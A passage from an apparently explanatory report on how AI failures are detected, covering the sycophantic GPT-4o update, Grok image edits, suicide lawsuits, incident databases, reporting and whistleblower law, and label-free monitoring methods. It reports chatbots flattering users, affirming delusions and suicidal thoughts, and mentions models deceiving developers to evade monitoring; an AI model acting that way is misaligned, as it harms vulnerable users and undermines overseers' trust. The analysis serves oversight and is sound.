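The flattering GPT-4o update got through several kinds of tests. OpenAI says it trains a model by having it answer prompts, rating the answers with a set of reward signals, and making higher-rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

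An invented example shows how the balance can tip. Each answer gets a score from the main signal and another from users' thumbs.

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs | Total with no weight on thumbs | Total with 40% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Training favours the candid answer until the weight on thumbs ratings passes one-third, then favours the flattering one. A modest change in that weight can therefore determine which behaviour the model learns.

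OpenAI then tested the update on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. An A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', suggested that people liked it. Expert testers who talked to the model were uneasy about its tone and style, though they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions.

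The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it partly relied on the same signal that had just changed the training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was to let the automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, but flattery harms people who have no bad intentions.

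OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it, but users noticed. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. It then rolled back the change fully, which took about 24 hours. By 30 April, several journalists had contacted Willison about the story.

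This is strong evidence for the view that failures surface quickly, because the public recognised within three days a fault that OpenAI's formal tests had missed. But users' approval had also helped cause the fault. Someone may enjoy hearing that their own business plan is brilliant and give the response a thumbs-up, yet see at once that something is wrong when a shared screenshot shows the same praise for a stranger's absurd plan.

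OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the measurements looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

### What made these failures quick to surface

Five conditions recur in the fast cases: people could easily share the output, a layperson could see it was wrong, it affected many people at once, those people had a public voice, and the operator could withdraw the system cheaply. The table compares these cases with Robodebt and the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

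| System | Easy to share | Obvious to a lay person | Many affected at once | Affected people had a voice | Cheap to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Yes, public posts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A-level formula | Yes, pupils compared grades | Yes, beside the teachers' grades | Yes, on one morning | Yes, with parents and schools | Fairly, since teachers' grades were ready |
| GPT-4o update | Yes, as screenshots | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes, an older version was ready |
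| Grok, July 2025 | Yes, public posts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robodebt | Partly, but the letters were private | Partly, for people who remembered their pay | Yes, after July 2016 | Little | No, the budget relied on the savings |
| Sepsis model | No | No | Spread over hospitals and years | No, patients seldom knew of the score | Probably, by switching off the alerts |

The first four conditions seem to affect mainly detection lag, and the cost of withdrawal mainly affects correction lag. Most of Robodebt's delay was correction lag, which fits the high cost of withdrawing it. A hospital could easily have turned off the sepsis alerts, but neither patients nor nurses could tell from a single alert how many cases the model missed.

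Six cases can suggest this pattern but can't test it, especially when four of them are examples of speed. A later episode with Grok also fits badly, because an easy remedy doesn't shorten the correction lag if the operator is reluctant to use it. In late December 2025 users began asking Grok to turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised pictures. The results were public and plainly wrong, many of the women protested, and X could have switched the feature off. Instead, X limited it to paying users on 9 January 2026 and didn't announce a block on such edits of real people until mid-January.

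### Why pupils could see the error

Nobody sat the A-level exams, so nobody could know what grade a pupil would have earned. Pupils could still object because, by unusual luck, their teachers had made separate predictions. Those applying to university already had predicted grades, and many learned their teachers' final assessments when the results came out.

If Ofqual had collected only rankings, a pupil with a disappointing B would have had no other grade to compare it with. Some pupils would have complained, as some do every year, but they would have struggled to show that the formula had lowered grades across the country. A rejected job applicant likewise has no second opinion about what the decision should have been.

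The comparison showed where grades differed, but not which were wrong. Teachers tend to predict generously, so some of the lowered grades may have been closer to what pupils would have earned. After the government returned to teachers' grades, 38% of results were an A or A*, compared with about 25% in 2019. Many of those grades were probably too high, but people rarely protest about an error in their favour, so the public largely ignored these mistakes after quickly noticing the ones that hurt pupils.

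### Slower allegations against GPT-4o

The flattering update lasted less than a week, but families and former users now blame GPT-4o for harms that developed over months. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). According to the family's law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the complaint alleges that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, affirmed his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

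Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, so his parents' case concerns GPT-4o more generally. The rollback returned users to an earlier version of the same model. If the allegations are true, OpenAI fixed the obvious form of the fault within days and left a less obvious one in place. The company acknowledged in its May 2025 account that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

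The alleged harm lacked most of the conditions for fast exposure. The conversations were private, and a person who feels understood has little reason to report a fault. Users came to harm separately, and some died, so relatives had to find the transcripts afterwards. GPT-4o had also become hard to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced it with a newer model in August 2025, users attached to GPT-4o objected so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days.

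The lawsuit came 137 days after Raine's death. That is a minimum for the delay before the allegations became public, because the conversations had begun months before the death. It is disputed when OpenAI recognized the problem. Seven further suits, filed on 6 November 2025 for six adults and a teenager, allege that the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). On that account, the problem was detected early and OpenAI dismissed the warnings.

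In the Raine case, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that the teenager's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions, according to Kang (2025) in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*.

Individual deaths can't show whether a chatbot raises the risk of suicide overall. About 9 people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 were typical, about 45,000 would die this way in a year even if the product had no effect. A 2% increase would mean 900 more deaths, and nobody could tell from a single case whether it was one of them. Researchers would have to compare large groups of similar people who did and didn't use the product, as with the hiring and tax disparities described earlier. Transcripts can still be important evidence in a particular case, because they record how the chatbot answered someone in distress.

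The litigation is at an early stage. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought twelve California suits together on 3 February and paused them until they had a trial judge. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers told that judge in late July to expect at least 50 suits, up from about two dozen, and that the proceedings could last for years. The judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant.

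By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly supported his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked the judge to halt the case in favour of the California suits, but he refused, partly because the company may have known different things about the risk of self-harm and the risk to others, Daily Journal reported.

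State governments have also sued. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent. They filed these suits nearly eighteen months after OpenAI withdrew the April update.

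## How long discovery takes and who makes it

A few famous cases can't show whether most AI failures surface quickly. Finding out requires dating and comparing many failures. Researchers have built collections large enough to try this, but most record when the public heard of a failure, which may be long after someone first understood it. They also leave out failures that nobody has found yet.

### Reconstructing a failure's dates

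A researcher usually starts with the first news story, which gives the date of exposure, and works backwards. Court filings and inquiry reports may show when the first complaints arrived and when the harm began. Michigan launched its unemployment software in October 2013, so the harm can't have started earlier. Claimants sued in April 2015, and their lawyers must have understood the problem by then. The detection lag was therefore 18 months at most, and could have been much shorter if the lawyers recognised the fault long before they sued.

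Identifying who first noticed a failure takes more judgement. A newspaper will credit its own reporter or the professor it interviewed, and may never hear of a clerk who raised the same fault two years earlier. Such people often appear in the record only when an inquiry can demand internal emails. Without the Royal Commission, a researcher would probably date the recognition of Robodebt's faults to the public criticism of January 2017 and not know about the legal advice of 2014. A thorough inquiry therefore tends to shorten the apparent detection lag and lengthen the apparent correction lag. In cases investigated less closely, what looks like slow detection may have been a failure to act on a known fault.

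Johnson and colleagues built timelines for their 40 contested algorithms from news articles, research, social media posts, court documents and public records. They dated each important event by month and year, which is precise enough for a welfare system that ran for years but not for a chatbot withdrawn within days. Some organisations abandoned their algorithm within hours of discovering the harm, while others kept using theirs for years. By the time of the study, the owners had abandoned 24 of the 40. Those still running included a system that allocates cash payments in Jordan.

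The researchers included only algorithms that had already been dropped or that critics wanted dropped, and they favoured cases with plenty of public documents. Their collection shows how widely delays vary, but not how long a typical delay is.

### What the databases show

Allmendinger and colleagues combined three public databases into a collection of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. The median gap between the start of a harm and its database date was 117 days, but a quarter of the gaps were five days or less and another quarter were 485 days or more. This suggests that some failures surface quickly, but delays of over a year are fairly common.

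Incident dates in databases are a poor substitute for discovery dates. More than two-thirds of the incidents come from the OECD's monitor, which groups news reports, so its dates largely reflect when journalists wrote about a harm. Someone may have discovered the failure well before then, as in the hypothetical housing benefit case, or may discover it only later. For example, a car crash may enter a database the next day, but investigators may need a year to establish that the driver-assistance software was at fault.

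The dating rules add further error. When a record gives only the year a harm began, Allmendinger and colleagues use 1 January. If a harm began sometime in 2021 and its database date is 10 March 2022, they count 433 days, although the true gap could be as short as 69. The incidents with no starting date may also have quite different delays from those with one.

The median also combines different kinds of events. About 43% of the incidents involve malicious use of AI, such as scams that use deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video). Someone who loses money to a scam may realise it within days, whereas a claimant may never learn that their benefit was miscalculated. Abraham and colleagues found a similar contrast within the AI Incident Database. For deepfake incidents after 2021, the median delay before a report was one day. For self-driving vehicles, the mean delay was 170 days, but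 a few very long delays can raise a mean, and the curve they fitted to the vehicle data implies a median of about 17 days.

Bajaj reports how long 36 public incidents took to detect, with a median of 72 hours. Infrastructure failures, such as a server running out of memory, took a median of two hours to detect, while failures of the evaluation system took 30 days.

The overall median is hard to reconcile with the 19 incidents that Bajaj classed as silent, defined as those discovered weeks or months later. They make up more than half of the sample, so the median should also be weeks or longer. Bajaj chose the cases and alone decided which were silent. An outside engineer checked 20 incidents, but only for the type of failure. The sample provides useful examples, but it can't establish how long detection usually takes.

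California requires companies that test self-driving cars there to report every collision within ten days, which provides a rare check on what news-based records leave out. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four vehicle incidents in any month, while the regulator received up to 22 collision reports. The two monthly counts had a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing two months for slow news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could be due to chance.

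Minor collisions seldom make the news, so the database's count is unlikely to match reported collisions closely. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, press coverage pushed the count up even as Cruise's reported collisions fell almost to zero. The delays in such a database are therefore those of newsworthy failures, which are probably easier to discover than others.

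Harms in private conversations are even less likely to be recorded. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations with American users in 2025. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for that year, six of them about individual people. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. But even if it were a hundred times too high, the database would still have missed almost all of these conversations.

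### How undiscovered failures distort the figures

Databases also make discovery look faster than it is because they can't include failures that are still hidden. Statisticians call this right truncation. Suppose 100 AI failures begin every month, and half of them surface after one month and half after five years. The table shows what a database would contain if it recorded every failure as soon as it surfaced.

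| Age of the database | One-month failures recorded | Five-year failures recorded | Average recorded delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1,150 | 0 | 1 month |
| 6 years | 3,550 | 600 | 10 months |
| 10 years | 5,950 | 3,000 | 21 months |

The true average lag is 30.5 months. After two years, the record contains only failures that surfaced within a month, so the recorded median is one month and the slow half is missing. Even after ten years, slow failures make up only a third of the entries, and the median is still one month.

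Rapid growth makes the distortion worse. If the number of new failures doubles every year, the slow ones surfacing today date from five years ago, when there were only a thirty-second as many new failures. They will make up about 3% of new entries, however old the database becomes. AI use has grown quickly, so recorded delays probably understate the true ones for this reason too.

Epidemiologists faced the same problem in the 1980s when they tried to measure how long people infected with HIV through blood transfusions took to develop AIDS. Their data included only people who had already fallen ill, which made the incubation period look too short. One solution, called reverse-time analysis, compares each delay only with cases that began long enough ago for a delay of that length to have shown up. In the simplest version, a researcher with the ten-year-old database would keep only the failures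 that began at least five years ago. That leaves 3,000 fast failures and 3,000 slow ones, the correct balance.

The method can't recover delays longer than the database's history, so the two-year-old database gives no sign of failures that take five years to discover. Restricting the analysis to old cases also means studying old technology. A researcher who did this in 2026 would learn about systems from 2021 and earlier, before ChatGPT existed.

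Another correction, nowcasting, estimates how many recent cases have yet to be reported. If a database usually receives 60% of incidents within four months and has 30 from four months ago, the true number is probably about 50. Abraham and colleagues applied nowcasting to AI incidents, and few others seem to have tried. They used it to correct monthly totals, not to estimate how long discovery takes. They also excluded delays of more than five years and impossible negative ones, which together usually made up 8–13% of the records. The five-year limit would remove cases like the Post Office's Horizon system and the French benefit scores.

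Allmendinger and colleagues did not correct their median of 117 days for truncation. The median is too short because failures are missing from the data, but late news coverage also makes the recorded lag too long for many of the failures included. Nobody knows which of these errors is larger.

### What each discoverer can see

The delay also depends on who can notice the failure. This table shows what different discoverers can see, with an approximate detection lag from a case described earlier.

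| Discoverer | Can see | Often can't see | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and other affected people | Their own results, and those that others share | How often the system is wrong | Flattering GPT-4o update, 3 days |
| Journalists | Many people's accounts, and documents they request or receive | Results on real cases | French benefit scores, 13 years |
| Academics | Patterns in large datasets | Systems whose owners refuse access | Epic's first sepsis model, 3 years |
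| Auditors and supervisory bodies | Internal records they can demand | Anything outside their remit | Swedish parental benefit checks, 5 years |
| Courts | Evidence the parties have to disclose | Harms that nobody sues over | Horizon, 20 years |
| Whistleblowers and other insiders | Internal tests and warnings | What happens to people afterwards | Robodebt, before it began |
| Deployers | Inputs, outputs and complaints for every case | Outcomes they never record | Amsterdam's welfare model, about 3 months |

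These examples don't show which kind of discoverer is fastest. Users caught the flattery quickly because it was obvious in the answers, whereas no single patient could have measured the sepsis model's accuracy. In France, journalists took 13 years partly because hardly anyone had asked for the code. Crediting one discoverer can also be misleading. In the Horizon case, the branch managers saw the shortfalls first, but it took a court to establish that the software could have caused them.

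Deployers have the widest view of anyone in the table, but even they may miss signs that only a cloud provider or the model's developer can see. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can see every indicator of harm. They also note that AI has no widely used system for recording near misses, which other high-risk industries collect routinely.

Companies seldom make public what they know about their failures. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that the companies involved had reported only 33 of them (1.7%). Companies may discover a larger share of their failures than this, because the filings exist to tell investors about financial risks. A company could find a fault, fix it and even notify a regulator without mentioning it in a filing.

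### Duties to report serious incidents

A legal duty to report could lead deployers to disclose more of what they know. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific reporting duties only in the European Union and California, with New York to follow in 2027. Separate rules cover particular products, such as medical devices and California's self-driving cars.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Providers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days for most other incidents. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider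 and the authorities.

The European Commission's 2025 proposal to postpone the high-risk rules became law in July 2026. The rules for systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and essential services will start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules for AI built into regulated products will start on 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems in the first group already on the market by 2 December 2027 will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later, though the August 2030 deadline for public authorities remains.

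The start date for incident reporting is less clear. The Act's general starting date remained August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists no separate date for incident reports. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the high-risk rules apply. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

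California's SB 53 covers only developers of the most advanced models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, even if no harm follows. New York has adopted the same definition. A biased hiring tool or an inaccurate hospital model would almost certainly fall outside that definition.

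In both the EU and California, the reporting deadline starts when a company learns of the incident. The deadlines limit how long the company can wait to report, but they don't directly shorten the detection lag, and a failure the company never notices doesn't trigger them. Neither system requires authorities to publish the reports, so researchers may not be able to use them to correct the public databases.

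Reporting rules can also miss harms that build up gradually. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, a 2026 conference paper, tested a set of reporting criteria on ten real and constructed incidents. One weakness it found in the EU and Californian rules is that they treat each incident separately. Rejecting one older job applicant is unlikely to count as a serious incident, even if the same software wrongly rejects thousands. The paper proposes setting tolerance levels for harms that continue over time, an approach borrowed from financial services.

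### Protection for whistleblowers

Insiders can reveal failures that their employers have no duty to report, but they may lose their jobs for it. The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US Senate bill, would forbid employers to punish staff for reporting AI security vulnerabilities or violations. Republican and Democratic senators introduced it on 15 May 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no progress since it was referred to a committee that day. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourages staff from going to the government.

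California has gone further with SB 53, which since January 2026 has barred developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who believed a chatbot was making users emotionally dependent would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of other laws.

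In the EU, a 2019 directive protects workers who have reasonable grounds to believe that they are reporting a breach of certain EU laws. From August 2026, those laws include the AI Act. But the Act's accuracy requirement for hiring models has been postponed until December 2027, so an employee who reports an inaccurate model before then can't point to a breach of that requirement. The employee might still be protected for reporting a breach of data protection law.

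Protection from retaliation doesn't ensure that anyone acts on a warning, as Colleen Taylor found with Robodebt. The EU directive partly addresses this by requiring organisations to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and to tell the whistleblower within three months what they have done or plan to do about it.

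## Whether falling performance can be detected without knowing the right answers

A lender that never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid can say it has no way to monitor its refusals. Label-free methods estimate a model's performance from its inputs and outputs alone. If they work, missing outcomes don't justify a long detection lag.

The methods compare new cases with a reference set, usually older cases with known outcomes. They try to estimate how a distribution shift has affected the model's accuracy. A distribution shift is a change between the data used to build the model and the data it now receives.

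### Alarms for changed inputs

The simplest monitors check only whether the inputs have changed. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, describes the population stability index (PSI) as the most common such measure in financial services. It sorts an input, such as age, into bands and compares the share of cases in each band:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

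Suppose half of a lender's past applicants were under 40, but three-quarters of this week's are. The population stability index is then 0.25 × ln 1.5 − 0.25 × ln 0.5, or about 0.27. Many firms treat anything above 0.2 as a significant change, so this shift would set off an alarm there.

Chance is one of two reasons such alarms can be wrong. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with batches drawn at random from a single dataset, so there was no real change to detect. With 50 cases a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 it raised alarms on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 or more it raised none. Singh used ten bands, so a batch of 50 put about five cases in each, but a band could easily get two or eight by chance.

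Other detectors worked better on small batches. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the old and new distributions of an input, averaged less than half a day of false alarms. When Singh then raised the ages of people in the data, the test detected the larger changes on up to 90% of days. Another detector gave equally few false alarms but almost never detected the change, so a low false-alarm rate alone doesn't show that a detector works.

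The other reason is that a real change may do no harm. If a model is 90% accurate for both younger and older applicants, it stays 90% accurate when the mix of ages changes. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) followed three models in use and found no association between shifts in their inputs or predictions and changes in their performance. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues note that engineers rely on these alarms even though the alarms are only weakly related to real losses of accuracy.

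Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to ignore harmless shifts by measuring disagreement. Their method generates many slightly different versions of a model's predictions, all plausible given the training data. It records how far these versions depart from the original model on familiar cases, then raises an alarm if they depart unusually far on new ones. Disagreement can also miss errors, because models trained on the same data may make the same mistake and therefore agree, as Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*.

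### Reweighting old results

An alarm doesn't measure the model's current accuracy. A hospital could estimate it by adjusting the results from a reference set, such as 200 past patients whose diagnoses it knows.

| | Sick | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 70 | 80 |

The model was right about 160 of 200 patients, or 80%. It flagged 60% of those patients, but it is flagging 78% of this month's patients, and the hospital doesn't have their diagnoses yet.

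Importance weighting gives each old case a weight according to how common cases like it have become:

weight = share of such cases now / share of such cases before

Flagged patients get a weight of 0.78/0.60, or 1.3, and the others get 0.22/0.40, or 0.55. The estimated accuracy is (90 × 1.3 + 70 × 0.55) / 200, or about 78%. In practice the weights usually depend on many inputs instead of a single flag. The method assumes that patients who have the same model inputs are as likely to be sick as before.

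Correcting for changed class frequencies relies on the opposite assumption, that sick patients look the way sick patients always have, and healthy ones likewise, but their proportions have changed. If *s* is the share who are now sick, then:

0.9*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*) = 0.78

This gives *s* = 0.8. The model correctly classifies 90% of sick patients and 70% of healthy ones, so its estimated accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70%, or 86%.

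The two methods give opposite results on the same records, one showing a fall in accuracy and the other a rise. Importance weighting would be right if the hospital had begun to receive older patients, who have higher test results and a higher risk of illness. The class-frequency correction would be right if there were an epidemic. The hospital needs to know which of these has happened, but it can't find out from the unlabelled records.

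*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) shows that there can still be a single answer when the class frequencies and a few of the inputs change together. In one test with simple linear models where only a few inputs changed, *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports a detection power of 0.848 for its own method and about 0.14 for the others.

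### Three estimates from the same four predictions

Other methods use the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Suppose a lender's model predicts that four applicants will repay, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. These average 0.75, so if the model is well calibrated, the lender can expect about 75% of such predictions to be right, before learning who repaid.

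The simplest estimate is the average:

estimated accuracy = (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.75

This assumes that the model is well calibrated on the new cases. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so engineers often first rescale the confidences until their average matches the known accuracy on the reference set.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a threshold instead. They choose a value *t* so that the share of reference cases with confidence above *t* equals the model's accuracy on those cases:

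estimated accuracy = share of new cases with confidence above *t*

If the model got 80% of the reference cases right, and its confidence was above 0.75 on 80% of all the reference cases, then *t* is 0.75. Two of the four new predictions exceed it, so the estimated accuracy is 50%. The confidences no longer have to be correct as probabilities, but the share of predictions above the threshold still has to match the share that are right.

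Zang and colleagues use a version of optimal transport that matches the predictions to a plausible set of outcomes with the smallest possible total mismatch. Suppose half of the lender's past borrowers repaid. The method then assigns two repayments and two defaults to the four applicants. For an applicant with a predicted 0.9 chance of repaying, the mismatch is 0.1 if the method assigns repayment and 0.9 if it assigns default. The total is smallest when the two applicants with the highest predicted chances are assigned repayment, with mismatches of 0.1 and 0.2, and the other two are assigned default, with mismatches of 0.7 and 0.6. The average mismatch, 0.4, is the estimated error rate, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. This method assumes that the proportions of repayments and defaults haven't changed.

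### Why every method needs an assumption

Now suppose a large local employer announces that it will close. Applicants become less likely to repay their loans, but the model's confidences stay the same because the same kinds of people apply, with the same wages and credit histories on file.

| Applicant | Model's confidence | Chance of repaying before | Chance of repaying after |
|---|---|---|---|
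| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Average confidence still gives an accuracy estimate of 75%, but true accuracy has fallen to 45%. The threshold and optimal transport estimates don't change either. The alarms for changed inputs don't go off, and importance weighting gives every old case a weight of 1.

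Garg and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Even a deployer who knows the old cases, their outcomes and the new inputs perfectly can't work out an arbitrary model's new accuracy without assuming something about the change. The assumption has to be strong enough to leave only one possible relation between inputs and outcomes, or P(Y | X) in the earlier notation. Otherwise, two situations could produce identical records but different accuracy, and a method that uses only the records would give the same estimate for both and be wrong in at least one. The hospital in the example faces this problem when it has to choose between 78% and 86%.

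*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) proposes a method based on optimal transport and acknowledges the same limit. A better algorithm won't remove this limit, but a deployer who knows more about the change may be able to choose the right assumption.

Solozobov saw the same pattern after altering data on about 590,000 card transactions to imitate different kinds of change and withholding the fraud labels for 30 to 180 days. The monitors detected every change that affected the inputs, but none that affected only the relation between inputs and fraud. This is a serious weakness in fraud detection because criminals try to make their transactions look like everyone else's. Solozobov adds that performance estimates based on a model's confidence tend to be too high in these conditions.

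### What the estimates got right and wrong

The impossibility result describes the worst case. Many real changes detectably alter the inputs, and some methods have estimated performance well. On new photographs of familiar objects, Garg and colleagues' best version of the threshold method was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But it was off by 18 points in one test where the objects belonged to familiar categories and were of types missing from the training data.

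*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, October 2026) describes a tool called MOVAL that adjusts a model's confidence separately for each class. A model trained mostly on common conditions tends to be overconfident when it predicts a common condition and underconfident when it predicts a rare one. A single adjustment for all classes can correct the average confidence while leaving both errors in place.

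The researchers tested MOVAL on six image tasks under 6,572 conditions, many of them artificial distortions. In one task, they trained a skin-lesion classifier on one collection of images and applied it to seven collections from elsewhere. Across the three classification tasks, the accuracy estimates from MOVAL's combined method were off by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method.

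The method did much worse on precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, where its average error was 24 points. Precision is what would show how many people a system wrongly accuses. Li and colleagues also chose a different combination of estimates for each task, so a deployer who must choose in advance may get worse results.

Leest and colleagues, also writing in October, studied what happens when the population changes and the data pipeline breaks at the same time. One of their examples is a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. More subscribers will leave if recorded listening falls because people have lost interest, but not if it falls because the software failed to match users to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros. The model receives much the same inputs in both cases.

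They measured the error in estimates of the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of true cases caught.

| What changed | Assume no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only for the kind of change it assumes. When both kinds of change happened together, the deployer would have done better to assume that performance hadn't changed.

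Leest and colleagues copy the known data faults into the reference set, then reweight it using only inputs that the faults haven't affected. In the subscriber data with missing values, this reduced the average error in estimated accuracy to 3.0 points, from 4.9 with importance weighting alone. The method usually gave the best estimates across their datasets, but for one set of loans with missing values, for example, assuming no change gave a better estimate of the F1 score.

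The approach depends on knowing about the faults. The researchers created the faults and, in the main tests, assumed that engineers had identified all of them. The estimates got worse when some faults went unidentified. In a simulated twelve-week run, the method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The deployer in that example would eventually have found out because outcomes arrived after 37 days, but a deployer that never receives outcomes would not.

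The most striking improvement came in November 2026, from Zang and colleagues' work on radar that distinguishes ships and buoys from wave reflections. They used 71 recordings from off the Chinese coast in different sea conditions. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and tested each on the other 70. They gave equal weight to different levels of true error so the many easy recordings wouldn't hide failures on the hard ones.

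| Method | Average error, two classes | Average error, five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 points | 38.3 points |
| Confidence threshold (better version) | 27.1 points | 31.4 points |
| Optimal transport | 3.8 points | 9.5 points |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 2.2 points | 6.2 points |

The confidence methods failed because the detectors were often confident when they were wrong. The threshold method that had come within a point of the true value on photographs was off by 27 points here, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence that a method will work in another.

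Optimal transport could detect a problem using the expected proportions of targets and waves. Assuming that those proportions hold is reasonable for a radar watching the same stretch of sea, but it would be risky for a fraud model during a crime wave. Zang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can miss errors that leave the overall proportions unchanged. If a detector mistakes ten ships for buoys and ten buoys for ships, the totals stay the same. A benefits office would have the same problem if its software began to flag 100 honest claimants in place of 100 cheats.

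### When one model grades another

Most of these methods don't apply directly to chatbots, whose answers don't fall into a few classes with known proportions. An operator can instead have a second language model grade a sample of live answers. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. It combines a classifier's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model, then estimates accuracy from how closely the classifier agrees with the combined predictions. The paper reports consistent improvements over earlier methods, but judging free text is harder than counting matching answers.

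The grader makes mistakes too, and the operator has to know how many. The earlier formula for converting a complaint rate into an error rate also works here, with the grader in place of the complainants.

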